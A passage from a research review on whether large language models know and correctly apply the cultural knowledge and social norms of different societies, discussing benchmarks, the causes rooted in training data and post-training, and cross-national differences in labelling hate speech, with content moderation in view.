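*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem. In most of the models it covers, accuracy falls by more than 10% when the cultural context is left implicit. A post awaiting review usually contains clues to the writer's society but no label, and interpreting an insult is much harder than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A moderation model may well have learned what a phrase means in Iran but not use that knowledge when it judges the post.

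### Does scale close the gap?

Larger models generally score higher on factual tests of this kind, but the gap between societies can still grow if scores rise most where they were already high. The table compares Macaron's results for India, where most models do well, and Ethiopia, where most do badly, to show whether the gap grows with model size. B stands for billions of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size.

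| Model | India | Ethiopia | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.5% | 37.5% | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 29.0% | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.5% | 41.5% | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0% | 26.5% | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 45.0% | 40.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 89.5% | 50.0% | 39.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% | 67.0% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (reasoning) | 97.0% | 87.5% | 9.5 |

From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the score rises by 27 points for India and by 4 for Ethiopia. Among the Qwen models both scores rise by about 20 points, and the gap stays roughly where it was. (Each country has only about 100 scenarios, so differences of a few points mean little, and the three Llama models also come from different releases.)

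Gemini 3 Flash nearly closes the gap. Its size is not public, but Flash is Google's lighter line of models, and this one also beat the older and heavier Gemini 2.5 Pro on Macaron as a whole, so something other than size must explain much of the improvement. Reasoning may be one cause, since switching it on in DeepSeek V3.1 cut the loss from using local languages from 5.6 points to 0.6. But reasoning doesn't always help, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse overall with it than without it.

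*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, finds that larger models do not consistently perform better. It examines the overall pattern of a model's knowledge, such as which countries have similar food, rather than single facts. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the researchers asked eight models the same question about 170 countries in each of nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each country, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. They then compared these probabilities between countries to map which ones the model treats as similar.

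Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns each map contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much countries agree. Currency should have many patterns and little agreement, because nearly every country has its own. Religion should have few patterns, with countries falling into separate blocks. Food should have many patterns but also considerable overlap, because neighbouring countries share ingredients and dishes.

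All eight models treated food like currency, as if national cuisines had nothing in common. Llama's 8B version matched human judgements better than its 70B version, and Gemma's 2B and 9B versions scored about the same. The human data are rather limited. Eighty people ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, and they too put national dishes near the country-specific end, along with currency. The study used only English and left out the large closed models, so it doesn't show whether Gemini 3 Flash would make the same mistake.

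A second experiment gives the measure some practical support. GPT-4o played users with the breakfast habits of ten volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users across 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on the maps, asked better questions and suggested more fitting recipes. Gemma did worse, despite strong results on factual tests. An automated judge did the scoring, and seven of the volunteers broadly agreed with its ranking, although they found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

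On this evidence, larger models know more facts about everyday life, but the improvement varies by society. For the societies that models know least about, newer training seems to have helped more than larger size.

### The objection that culture is not trivia

Nearly all these tests assume that questions about culture have correct answers. Zhou and colleagues object that culture is a process people carry on and argue over as they interact, and that the meaning of an act depends on who does it to whom. They cite a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" style of English. A girl might use it to help her immigrant parents understand her, or to mock a classmate. No list of facts about Asian Americans would show which she was doing, yet moderators often have to make that distinction.

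They also doubt that researchers can collect cultural facts from text. For example, people in the American Midwest have a habit of calling fizzy drinks "pop", but the sentence "Midwesterners say pop" expresses a belief about them. Text about a group contains mostly beliefs like this, so a dataset built from it gathers stereotypes and leaves out whatever nobody thinks worth mentioning. This criticism applies to the sentences in Shen and colleagues' country-naming task, which came from a web crawl. It applies much less to BLEND, whose annotators answered from their own lives and could not use search engines.

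Zhou and colleagues propose localisation as a more modest aim than cultural competence. This means deciding what a system is for and whom it serves, then testing it in that setting. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. A moderation system would need testing on posts from the communities it moderates, and a good score on questions about snacks and festivals would be weak evidence that it moderates well. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) suggests testing whether a system takes into account that practices vary and can help to clear up misunderstandings. It argues that these abilities would be useful even if the system had information about a user's background, because cultures keep changing.

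The newer tests meet part of the objection. CulturALL puts its questions into situations, Macaron's annotators were told to avoid both stereotypes and obscure trivia, and the unit and recipe experiments measure how a model uses its knowledge. But CulturALL accepts only questions with an objective answer, and BLEND's multiple-choice questions treat the most popular answer as correct. In the original BLEND, an average of only 3.16 out of five annotators supported that answer. Tests built this way can't show whether a model understands a disagreement within a society, such as the one in Iran over the hijab.

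BLEND has another gap that matters for sexist content. Its question writers were told to avoid stereotypical questions such as "Who usually does the house chores?" This rule is sensible for a general quiz, but gendered abuse often relies on stereotypical expectations of this kind, as the joke about the beaten wife did. A model can score very high on BLEND without answering any questions about them.

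## Can models tell what behaviour is acceptable in a given society?

When the prompt states the local rule, current models can nearly always determine whether someone's behaviour breaks it. When the prompt names only the country, some models classify a large share of rude behaviour as polite. Models also treat societies as much more alike than people's own answers show. Norms about women and men add a difficulty, because a moderator has to understand sexist norms without applying them.

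### One story at three levels of context

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website based on interviews with members of each community. GPT-4 turned them into stories about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners, leaving out anything that would reveal the country. After each story, the model being tested must answer "yes", "no" or "neither" when asked whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable.

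In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand. The prompt can give three amounts of help:

- **The rule:** "avoid eating with your left hand". The model only has to compare Sarah's behaviour with the rule.
- **An abstract value and the country:** "hygiene in dining" and "India". The model has to recall that table hygiene in India involves using the right hand.
- **The country alone:** "India". The model also has to notice that the hand is the detail that matters.

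Two graduate students who were given the rule judged 480 stories and got 95.6% right. Students from India, China and South Korea who were given the value and the country got 91.6% right for their own countries, but judged only 12 stories per country. Rao and colleagues did not test people who were given only the country.

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, repeated the test with newer models on a corrected set of 2,615 stories.

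| Context in the prompt | People | Best models in 2024 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 95.6% | up to 87.6% | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Value and country | 91.6% | 59–63% | 62.6% | 71.5% |
| Country alone | not tested | 51–56% | 55.9% | 65.3% |

GPT-4 had the 87.6% score, perhaps with some advantage from having written the stories. The next best model, Mistral-7B, scored 81.8%.

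Singh and colleagues found a flaw in the test that accounts for much of why the bottom row shows so little improvement over two years. "Neither" is the correct answer for 797 of the stories, or 30.5%, and each of these is paired with an unrelated rule. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is about not wearing old or dirty clothes. A model given this rule can recognise that it doesn't apply. When the prompt contains only "Peru", nothing in it indicates that the question is about clothes, so the model judges Maria's manners and is marked wrong.

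A model that never answered "neither" but judged all the other stories correctly would therefore score 69.5% when given only the country. Gemini's 65.3% is close to that limit.

### What the country name fails to supply

Singh and colleagues also ran a fairer version of the test. They kept only the 1,818 stories in which someone follows or breaks the relevant norm, and made the models answer yes or no.

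| Context in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Luna: violations accepted | GPT-5.6 Luna: good behaviour rejected | Gemini 3.8 Flash: violations accepted | Gemini 3.8 Flash: good behaviour rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2.6% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Value and country | 25.3% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Country alone | 40.2% | 3.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% |

Both models can apply a rule they have been given. Without the rule, GPT-5.6 Luna errs mostly by accepting behaviour that breaks a local norm. Gifts are the hardest subject, because the rules about them can depend on a number or a colour. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the behaviour acceptable in 19 of 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, while Gemini did so in one.

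The middle row helps explain the drop. A phrase such as "hygiene in dining" contains no fact about India, yet hints like this cut GPT-5.6 Luna's acceptance of violations from 40.2% to 25.3%. In many of those cases, the model had probably learned the relevant fact but failed to apply it to the story. Some hints may give the answer away, though, since "respect for the host's time" makes a late guest look bad in any country. So the drop between giving the model the rule and giving it only the country name is partly a failure of contextual reasoning and partly missing knowledge, and NormAd's accuracy scores alone can't separate the two.

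*CultureForest* (2026) tries to separate knowing a society's norms from applying them. Each of its 5,378 questions depends on three norms from one of 53 countries or regions. It counts a model as knowing a norm if the model calls the norm true and its opposite false. Models did better on questions whose norms they knew, but GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy of the leading models even though it knew the fewest norms. *The "Knowledge–Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models often knew about taboos from 77 countries and regions but failed to respect them in conversation.

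Supplying a society's norm in the prompt is also risky, because models may follow it even when it is wrong. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models a scenario with two possible responses, named the country, and added either its true norm or a contradictory one. The models mostly followed whichever norm they were given. Their accuracy was between 92.6% and 98.3% with the true norm, but only between 16.2% and 44.0% with the contradictory one, compared with 50% for guessing. A moderation policy that misdescribed a local custom would probably mislead them in the same way.

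### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Reasoning might explain the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, because Gemini always reasons before it answers and Singh and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning. A second run makes this less likely. When GPT-5.6 Luna had to write a short rationale first, its average accuracy on the two kinds of story rose by only about two points when it was given just the country, while the small open model Gemma-4B gained about eight. However, a short rationale differs from long hidden reasoning, and Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off for a direct comparison.

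*CultureForest* is less encouraging. In its easiest version, a model picks the one response out of four that respects all three norms, and the leading models all score above 90%. In a harder version, the model judges each response separately, which is closer to what moderators do, and must get all four right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 96.3% to 50.6%, GPT-5.2 from 92.4% to 53.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 91.6% to 52.2%. The scoring rule exaggerates the fall, since a model that judged each response correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 52% of the time.

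Reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score in the harder version from 52.8% to 49.3%. In a comparison across model sizes, reasoning raised average scores slightly but widened the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring countries in both versions. It seems to help most when a model has the relevant facts and needs to combine them, as in the counting questions about wedding gifts, but it can't supply a norm that the model never learned.

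Reminding models to consider norms also has uneven effects. *LoSoNA* (2026) tests whether a model can infer the norms of a group chat from earlier messages. When the prompt explicitly mentioned norms, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.6%, but several other models improved little or got worse.

### How different do models take societies to be?

Models have probably been trained on many etiquette guides, but these describe norms that someone thought worth explaining to foreigners, and most norms never appear in them. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 ordinary scenarios (15 behaviours in each of 10 situations). They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating on a scale from −2.5 (inappropriate) to +2.5 (appropriate).

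All four models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. Their estimates had an average correlation with the real ratings of between 0.23 and 0.33 across scenarios. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about other cultures' sexual manners than about when people there talk. Asking the models in the local language helped a little.

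The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna made the opposite error on NormAd. A model can overlook a specific taboo about gifts and still be too strict about ordinary conduct, and that strictness could lead to over-flagging.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth model the United States came second. But these default ratings were not especially close to the ones Americans gave. Depending on the model, the real United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. On everyday norms, then, the Western default resembles the models' idea of America more than it resembles America. (The survey's respondents were mostly students and not national samples, although each society's averages hardly changed when the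 researchers counted only the students.)

### When the literal reading misleads

A passenger in an Iranian taxi asks what the fare is, and the driver answers, "Be my guest this time." The driver expects the passenger to insist on paying. The offer is an example of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) presents 450 role-play scenarios that test whether models can take part in such exchanges. Taarof is expected in 70% of them and out of place in the rest. GPT-4 compared each answer with the expected behaviour and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

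Where Persian etiquette called for taarof, five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, behaved appropriately in 34–42% of cases. The figure was 81.8% for native Persian speakers, 60.0% for people of Iranian heritage and 42.3% for non-Iranians, with 11 people in each group. Where directness was appropriate, the models were right in 76–93% of cases. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations.

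Switching the prompts from English to Persian raised every model's score, by 11 to 33 points. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models' scores. These models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that they didn't apply when prompted in English, even when the prompt named the country.

These models are old, and the test measures how they respond as guests or passengers, whereas a moderator has to interpret what other people say. The human answers show more directly what could go wrong in moderation. In one scenario, a host in Iran presses chocolate on a guest who has already declined and says, "I won't take no for an answer." A non-Iranian participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!" The participant mistook a ritual of hospitality for aggression, much as Meta's reviewers mistook a figure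 of speech for a threat. But a man in Iran who sends the same phrase to a woman after she has turned him down may be harassing her, so a moderator can't assume it is always harmless there.

### Norms about women and men

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the gender of the person speaking to the model. GPT-4o responded appropriately to women in 43.6% of cases and to men in 30.9%. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 46.4% of cases for women and 32.7% for men. Iranians may use more taarof with women, according to earlier research the study cites, so the models could be reflecting a real difference.

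Models' explanations suggest that they can choose the right behaviour without understanding the norm behind it. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because the man customarily pays. Insisting was correct, but the norm requires it whatever the other person's gender. The model also assumed it was playing a man, with no basis in the prompt. A score based only on behaviour counts this answer as cultural competence, although the model reached it through a stereotype.

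Developers try to train or prompt such stereotypes out of models. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, asked whether this also damages models' knowledge of a culture. They wrote pairs of questions in Japanese that differ in only one sentence. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a man and a woman in a relationship, and the question is which of them is female, though neither surname reveals gender.

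- In the bias version, Suzuki has been violent towards Sato. This doesn't show who is female, so the correct answer is "unknown", and choosing Sato reflects a stereotype.
- In the cultural version, Sato celebrated Shichi-Go-San at the ages of three and seven. Girls celebrate this festival at those ages and boys at five, so Sato is female.

The researchers scored bias as (biased answers − counter-biased answers) / all valid answers. A score of 0 means the answers lean neither way, and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype. They tested ten models with an ordinary prompt and with four prompts meant to reduce bias. The simplest warned the model against biased answers, and others made it identify the stereotyped option or revise its first answer.

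When bias fell, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, by up to 75% of its original value. Across all models and prompts, the changes in bias and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61. Fine-tuning one model on questions about other kinds of bias, such as religion and disability, also lowered both. Scores on a test of general commonsense barely changed in most cases.

That last contrast is weaker than it looks, because the debiasing prompts made models answer "unknown" more often and the general test, which has no "unknown" option, could not show the same kind of damage. The cultural questions also come from only 66 templates, and most of the models scored just 37–53% on them from the start, where guessing gives 33%. The exception was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which scored 66.6% and had a fairly low bias score, so greater cultural knowledge doesn't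 have to come with more bias.

A warning about stereotypes made the models less likely to draw any conclusion about gender, including correct ones, even though it couldn't erase whatever they knew about Shichi-Go-San. A moderation prompt that tells a model to avoid gender stereotypes could similarly make the model less likely to label a joke as relying on one.

### Knowing, endorsing and recognising a norm

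Tests often fail to distinguish three ways a model can relate to a norm. Knowing a norm means being able to say that people in a society hold it. Endorsing it means treating it as right and judging people by it. Recognising its use against someone means seeing that a particular statement relies on the norm to demean, threaten or punish that person.

A moderator has to know a society's norms and recognise when a post relies on them, without endorsing them. A reviewer who knew and endorsed the norm behind the Iraqi caption about the beaten wife would see the beating as fair punishment and leave the post up.

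The Iranian video shows how a model's knowledge of a norm can turn into endorsement of it and make moderation worse. Asked whether it is socially acceptable for a woman in Iran to go out without a hijab, a model might answer "no", and a test built like NormAd could mark that as correct. Rao and colleagues concede that their source records only the dominant view in each country. If a moderation system based its decision on that answer, the decision would favour the man in the video over the woman and the user who praised her.

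Few norm tests separate what people do from what they ought to do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) come closer than most in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They made male and female versions of 450 stories about people breaking everyday norms, and asked 871 people how an onlooker would and should react. The options ranged from doing nothing to gossip, confrontation and calling the authorities. People expected strangers to do nothing 60% of the time, and their judgements did not reliably depend on the offender's gender.

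The six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, overestimated how much people punish norm violations and endorsed more punishment than people do. When asked what onlookers should do, the models tended to move from gossip to open confrontation, although some favoured doing nothing when the onlooker was a stranger. People preferred restraint in both cases. The stories used common American names and came from an English-language collection, so the result may not hold for other societies.

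None of this measures whether a model recognises when a norm is being used to attack someone. A test for this would need pairs of posts that mention the same norm for different purposes. For example, a woman might write, "In my village they say a wife who answers back has earned a slap," to describe what she grew up with, while a man might post the same sentence under a photograph of his neighbour's bruised face to suggest she deserved it.

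## Where does the narrow perspective come from?

To build a language model, developers first collect text, mostly from the web, split it into short pieces called tokens, and train the model to predict the next token. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. In post-training, developers use example answers and ratings to teach the model how to respond. Gaps in a model's cultural knowledge seem to come mainly from pretraining, while its opinions come more from post-training. Controlled experiments show how post-training shapes opinions, but much of the evidence about the pretraining text is correlational.

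### The training text

Developers rarely publish the mix of languages they train on. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated it by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identifying the language of each passage. For Llama 2, whose language mix is public, this method ranked the languages roughly correctly. The table compares three newer model families with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers draw on heavily.

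| | English | Chinese | Languages outside the web's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | 1.0% |

Arabic, Persian, Hindi and Swahili all belong in the last column. If the estimates are roughly right, the large share of English on the web explains only part of the imbalance, and developers' choices about which text to keep must explain the rest. Qwen, a Chinese model, has far more Chinese in its training data than the others, but the data is still mostly English.

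Takase and Honda also studied how training on Japanese text affects a model. Scores on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions rose with the total computing power used in training, regardless of language, while scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computing power used to train on Japanese. These are correlations across models from different developers, but some of the models were made by training others further, which allows before-and-after comparisons. On one set of questions about Japan, a Llama model's score rose from 30.7% to 58.3% after training on another 210 billion Japanese tokens, while a Qwen model's score fell from 35.4% to 32.3% after training on only 18 billion more. The developers changed other things too, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the Japanese text.

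*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) also links what a model knows about a culture to how often that culture appears in its training data. The study asked OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, about food and clothing in 110 cultures. For cultures that appeared often in the data, the model gave more answers with specific items it had memorised, and for some rare cultures it gave none. It also named extremely common items whatever the culture.

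*WikiOriginQA* (2026) reports that models do better on questions drawn from non-English Wikipedias when the subject also has an English article. Subjects with an English article are probably also more famous, so the article itself may not be the cause of the improvement.

The content of the text matters as well as its language. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) collected cultural items from 29 countries and found that Wikidata, a large open database, mostly describes them in English, whatever the country. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the collection, while food and clothing had little documentation. A model can therefore read a lot about Egypt without learning how Egyptians dress for a wedding. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o for dishes or festivals without naming a country, American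 items dominated the answers.

Training text in a local language may have been translated from another language. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on a public Arabic dataset machine-translated from English web pages. The translation presumably keeps the assumptions of the people who wrote the English, though the study did not test this.

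If a shortage of text is the cause, the solution is to train models on more text that people in a society wrote for each other. A larger model trained on the same English-heavy data should improve little, which would fit the small gain for Ethiopia from the smallest Llama model to the largest.

### Common words that confuse models

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because models also have trouble with some very common Arabic words. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes and other things from Arab and Western cultures. They asked models to pick out these names from the same sentences in Arabic and English. In English, Llama 3.3 70B found 98.6% of the Arab places and 99.9% of the Western ones. In Arabic, it found 80.7% and 95.6%. It also found 63.4% of Arab women's names and 77.4% of Western women's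 names in Arabic, but the gap nearly vanished for food and men's names. The model and the sentences stayed the same, so something about how the model processes Arabic must explain most of the drop.

Naous and Xu then counted how often each name occurs in mC4, a large web collection. Models did worse on Arab names that occur fewer than ten times, as the shortage explanation predicts, but also on those that occur more than a million times. Many of these names are also ordinary words. "Makloube", for example, is a dish, but the Arabic word also means "flipped". Western names rarely have a second meaning in Arabic because writers spell them by sound. On common Arab place names with a second meaning, even the models with about 70 billion parameters got barely 70% right, while most models got nearly 90% right on those without one. Words shared with Persian or Urdu cause similar problems. For example,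 the name of one Moroccan town is spelled like the Persian word for "weight".

Tokenization may make this worse. The usual methods give a very common word its own token, so the dish and the adjective share a token. Models did worst on names that were a single token, and the models with the largest Arabic vocabularies had the most difficulty with these names.

The comparison between Arabic and English is a controlled test, but the explanations for its results are correlational. The web collection only approximates the models' training data, and Naous and Xu did not retrain a model with different tokens. If they are right, more Arabic text won't fix the problem, and a larger Arabic vocabulary could make it worse. Many Arabic women's names are also ordinary words (Amal means "hope"), so a moderation model might not detect that a post is about a particular woman. But failing to recognize a name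 is very different from holding Western values, and this mechanism can't explain the value survey results.

### Knowledge that stays in one language

A model may learn a fact in Persian and be unable to use it in English. It is hard to test this on real facts because nobody knows how often a model has read each one in each language. Gaber and colleagues got round this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They added documents about each fact to the training text a chosen number of times in each language, trained models from scratch, and fitted this equation:

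accuracy in language A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

N_A and N_B are the numbers of times the fact appeared in languages A and B. The transfer score, 100 × β_B / β_A, measures how much one document in language B helps with questions in A, compared with one document in A. A score of 100% would mean the language of the document makes no difference.

For English and Arabic, the average score across the two directions was 0.9%. This means 1,000 documents in one language helped with questions in the other about as much as nine documents in the same language as the questions would have. English and Russian scored 1.9%.

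Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and much else, so Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Transfer was still roughly zero. It rose to 82.7% when each token shared half of its internal representation with its counterpart. Separate tokens are therefore enough to prevent transfer. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training raised the Arabic score only to 12.6%, so other differences between the languages probably matter too.

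This is the clearest experiment on any of the proposed causes, but its main models had only 360 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 5.9%. The leading models are far larger, and some score almost equally well in English and local languages on Macaron, the test built from fixed question templates. Either they overcome much of the barrier, or their training data included the relevant facts in both languages.

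Training on a second language can change how a model represents English words. *Double Trouble* (2026) found such differences between English-only models and bilingual models that had seen the same amount of English. These differences don't show that the bilingual models know more about the other culture.

Sometimes a model has the cultural knowledge but needs a cue to use it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found that models did worse on questions in the local language than on English questions that named the culture, but that adding one random word from the culture to the local-language questions greatly reduced the gap. A single word can't teach a model the answer, so the models must have known many of the answers already.

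### Is cultural knowledge better expressed in English?

*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, EACL 2026) extracted GPT-4o's knowledge of daily life in five countries as knowledge graphs, which link if–then statements into chains. For example, if someone in Indonesia looks for breakfast, they may have lontong (a rice cake) and then choose a side dish. The researchers built a graph for each country in English and, except for England, another in the local language. Two native speakers per country checked a sample to see whether each statement was correct and specific to the culture, and whether the chains made sense.

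| Country | Specific to the culture (English / local language) | Correct (English / local language) | Coherent chains (English / local language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8% / 59.1% | 86.9% / 85.2% | 70.2% / 59.9% |
| Egypt | 56.9% / 13.4% | 89.2% / 82.8% | 96.1% / 89.9% |
| Japan | 72.7% / 55.9% | 88.3% / 83.4% | 42.9% / 63.9% |
| Indonesia | 40.0% / 42.1% | 81.0% / 70.7% | 72.2% / 73.9% |

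Tonga and colleagues conclude that models represent cultural knowledge most effectively through English. The results for China and Egypt fit this, but in Indonesian the statements were slightly more specific and the chains slightly more coherent, and the Japanese chains were much more coherent than the English ones. The 13.4% for Egypt also looks worse than it is. Most of the Arabic statements were correct, but they were true of many places. (The English graph about England scored only 40.0% on the same measure.)

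The researchers then gave smaller models relevant parts of the graph as hints for multiple-choice questions. With prompts in English, single statements in Indonesian raised the average score on Indonesian culture by 1.0 point, and English ones by 0.8. On Arab culture, Arabic statements raised the average by 0.4 points and English ones lowered it by 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B gained much more than average, rising from 49.3% to 59.6% with Arabic statements and to 53.6% with English ones. The Arabic statements were therefore more useful hints, even though evaluators had rated them lower. Whole chains in either language lowered the average on Arab culture. The chains worked better for writing short stories in English, which human judges found more culturally relevant for every model and country tested.

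GPT-4o may simply write better in English. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate skill in a language from access to knowledge, using about 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions and local ones in both English and the local language, and estimated the model's ability on each set with an adjustment for difficulty. Their measure of access is a difference between two differences:

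knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

On the general questions, models scored an average of 0.79 higher on the ability scale in English. After correcting for this advantage, the local language gave better access to local knowledge than English in 98% of model-language combinations. The newest closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in the local language on most local questions even without the correction.

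The 98% figure probably overstates how well local languages do. The local questions came from local sources and were machine-translated into English, while the general questions were translated from English. If translation makes questions even slightly harder, it inflates the gap through both halves of the formula. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. Even so, the uncorrected results for the newest models are hard to reconcile with the idea that English is the best language for questions about any culture.

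If access is the problem, asking in the local language or adding a cue should help without new training. Supplying English documents about Iran might not help much with a prompt in Persian.

### Example answers and ratings

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, which follows, raters choose the better of two answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. An obvious suspicion is that American raters give models an American perspective.

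Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found early support for this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, which compared open models before and after post-training on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 points more than with Jordanians and 2.5 points less than with Nigerians. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 4.5 points more than with Jordanians and 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Its agreement with Germans and Australians, relative to Americans, did not change significantly. Part of the shift could be an artefact, since a model that has not yet learned to answer questions may spread its choices almost evenly and so resemble everyone about equally.

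The same study gives two reasons to doubt that raters are the main cause. First, the rater for three of the four chat models was GPT-4, not a person. Second, the reward model that scored answers during the training of one chat model, Starling, ranked countries much as Americans do in polls, but the finished chat model did not pick up this ranking. Ryan and colleagues worked with models that others had released, so they could show that post-training as a whole shifted opinions, but not which part of it was responsible.

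In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) changed one part of training at a time. They fine-tuned the same base models on different sets of example answers and tracked the models' positions on topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning on real conversations with GPT-3.5 made a small Llama model much more neutral about immigration, while a synthetic set of instructions made it more supportive. Most of the change came early in training. Preference training on a standard dataset then usually changed positions less, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, though one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 percentage points. When the researchers wrote pairs of answers with opposing values, preference training could change a model's position considerably.

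Recruiting raters from more countries will probably do little to broaden a model's perspective if they choose between two answers with the same outlook. Changing the example answers should help more.

Training can also amplify a small imbalance in those examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups in 11 proportions. When one group supplied 70% of the answers, the models typically sided with it on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration, but they still favoured the larger group. Another round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples could undo the preference. A common form of preference training needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to undo a strong preference, and with some sequences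 of training methods, no mixture of examples undid it.

The groups were American, such as Democrats and Republicans, so applying the result to countries is an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues also trained smaller models from other families on their models' answers to tasks that contained no opinion questions, and the smaller models still picked up the original models' preferences. A developer in Cairo or Beijing who trains on an American model's answers might therefore import its opinions without including any questions about values. This may help explain why models from different countries lean the same way.

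## Does the same bias appear when models judge hate speech?

Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion, an ethnicity or a gender. Two research teams had people in several countries judge the same material, and both found that the best model agreed most with the Americans. One team used only English posts, so weak language skills probably don't explain its result. Tests that compare languages find larger differences, and models do worst on Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters, but these differences may have little to do with culture. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models or models more than a year old.

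### The same English posts in five countries

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) introduced CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Of these, 980 came from an existing collection that is mostly North American. The researchers found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube, using keywords suggested by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five people in each of those countries and five in the United States labelled every post as hateful or not, and each country's label was its majority vote.

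All five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts. Any two countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. For example, the Australian and British majorities judged a post calling Malays "holier than thou" hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not.

Much of this disagreement is unrelated to nationality. Lee and colleagues also pooled the annotators from all five countries and drew two random groups of five for each post. These mixed groups agreed on 81% of posts, so pairs of countries disagreed only about two percentage points more often, on average. But Singapore and South Africa disagreed seven points more often than the mixed groups, far more than chance would produce.

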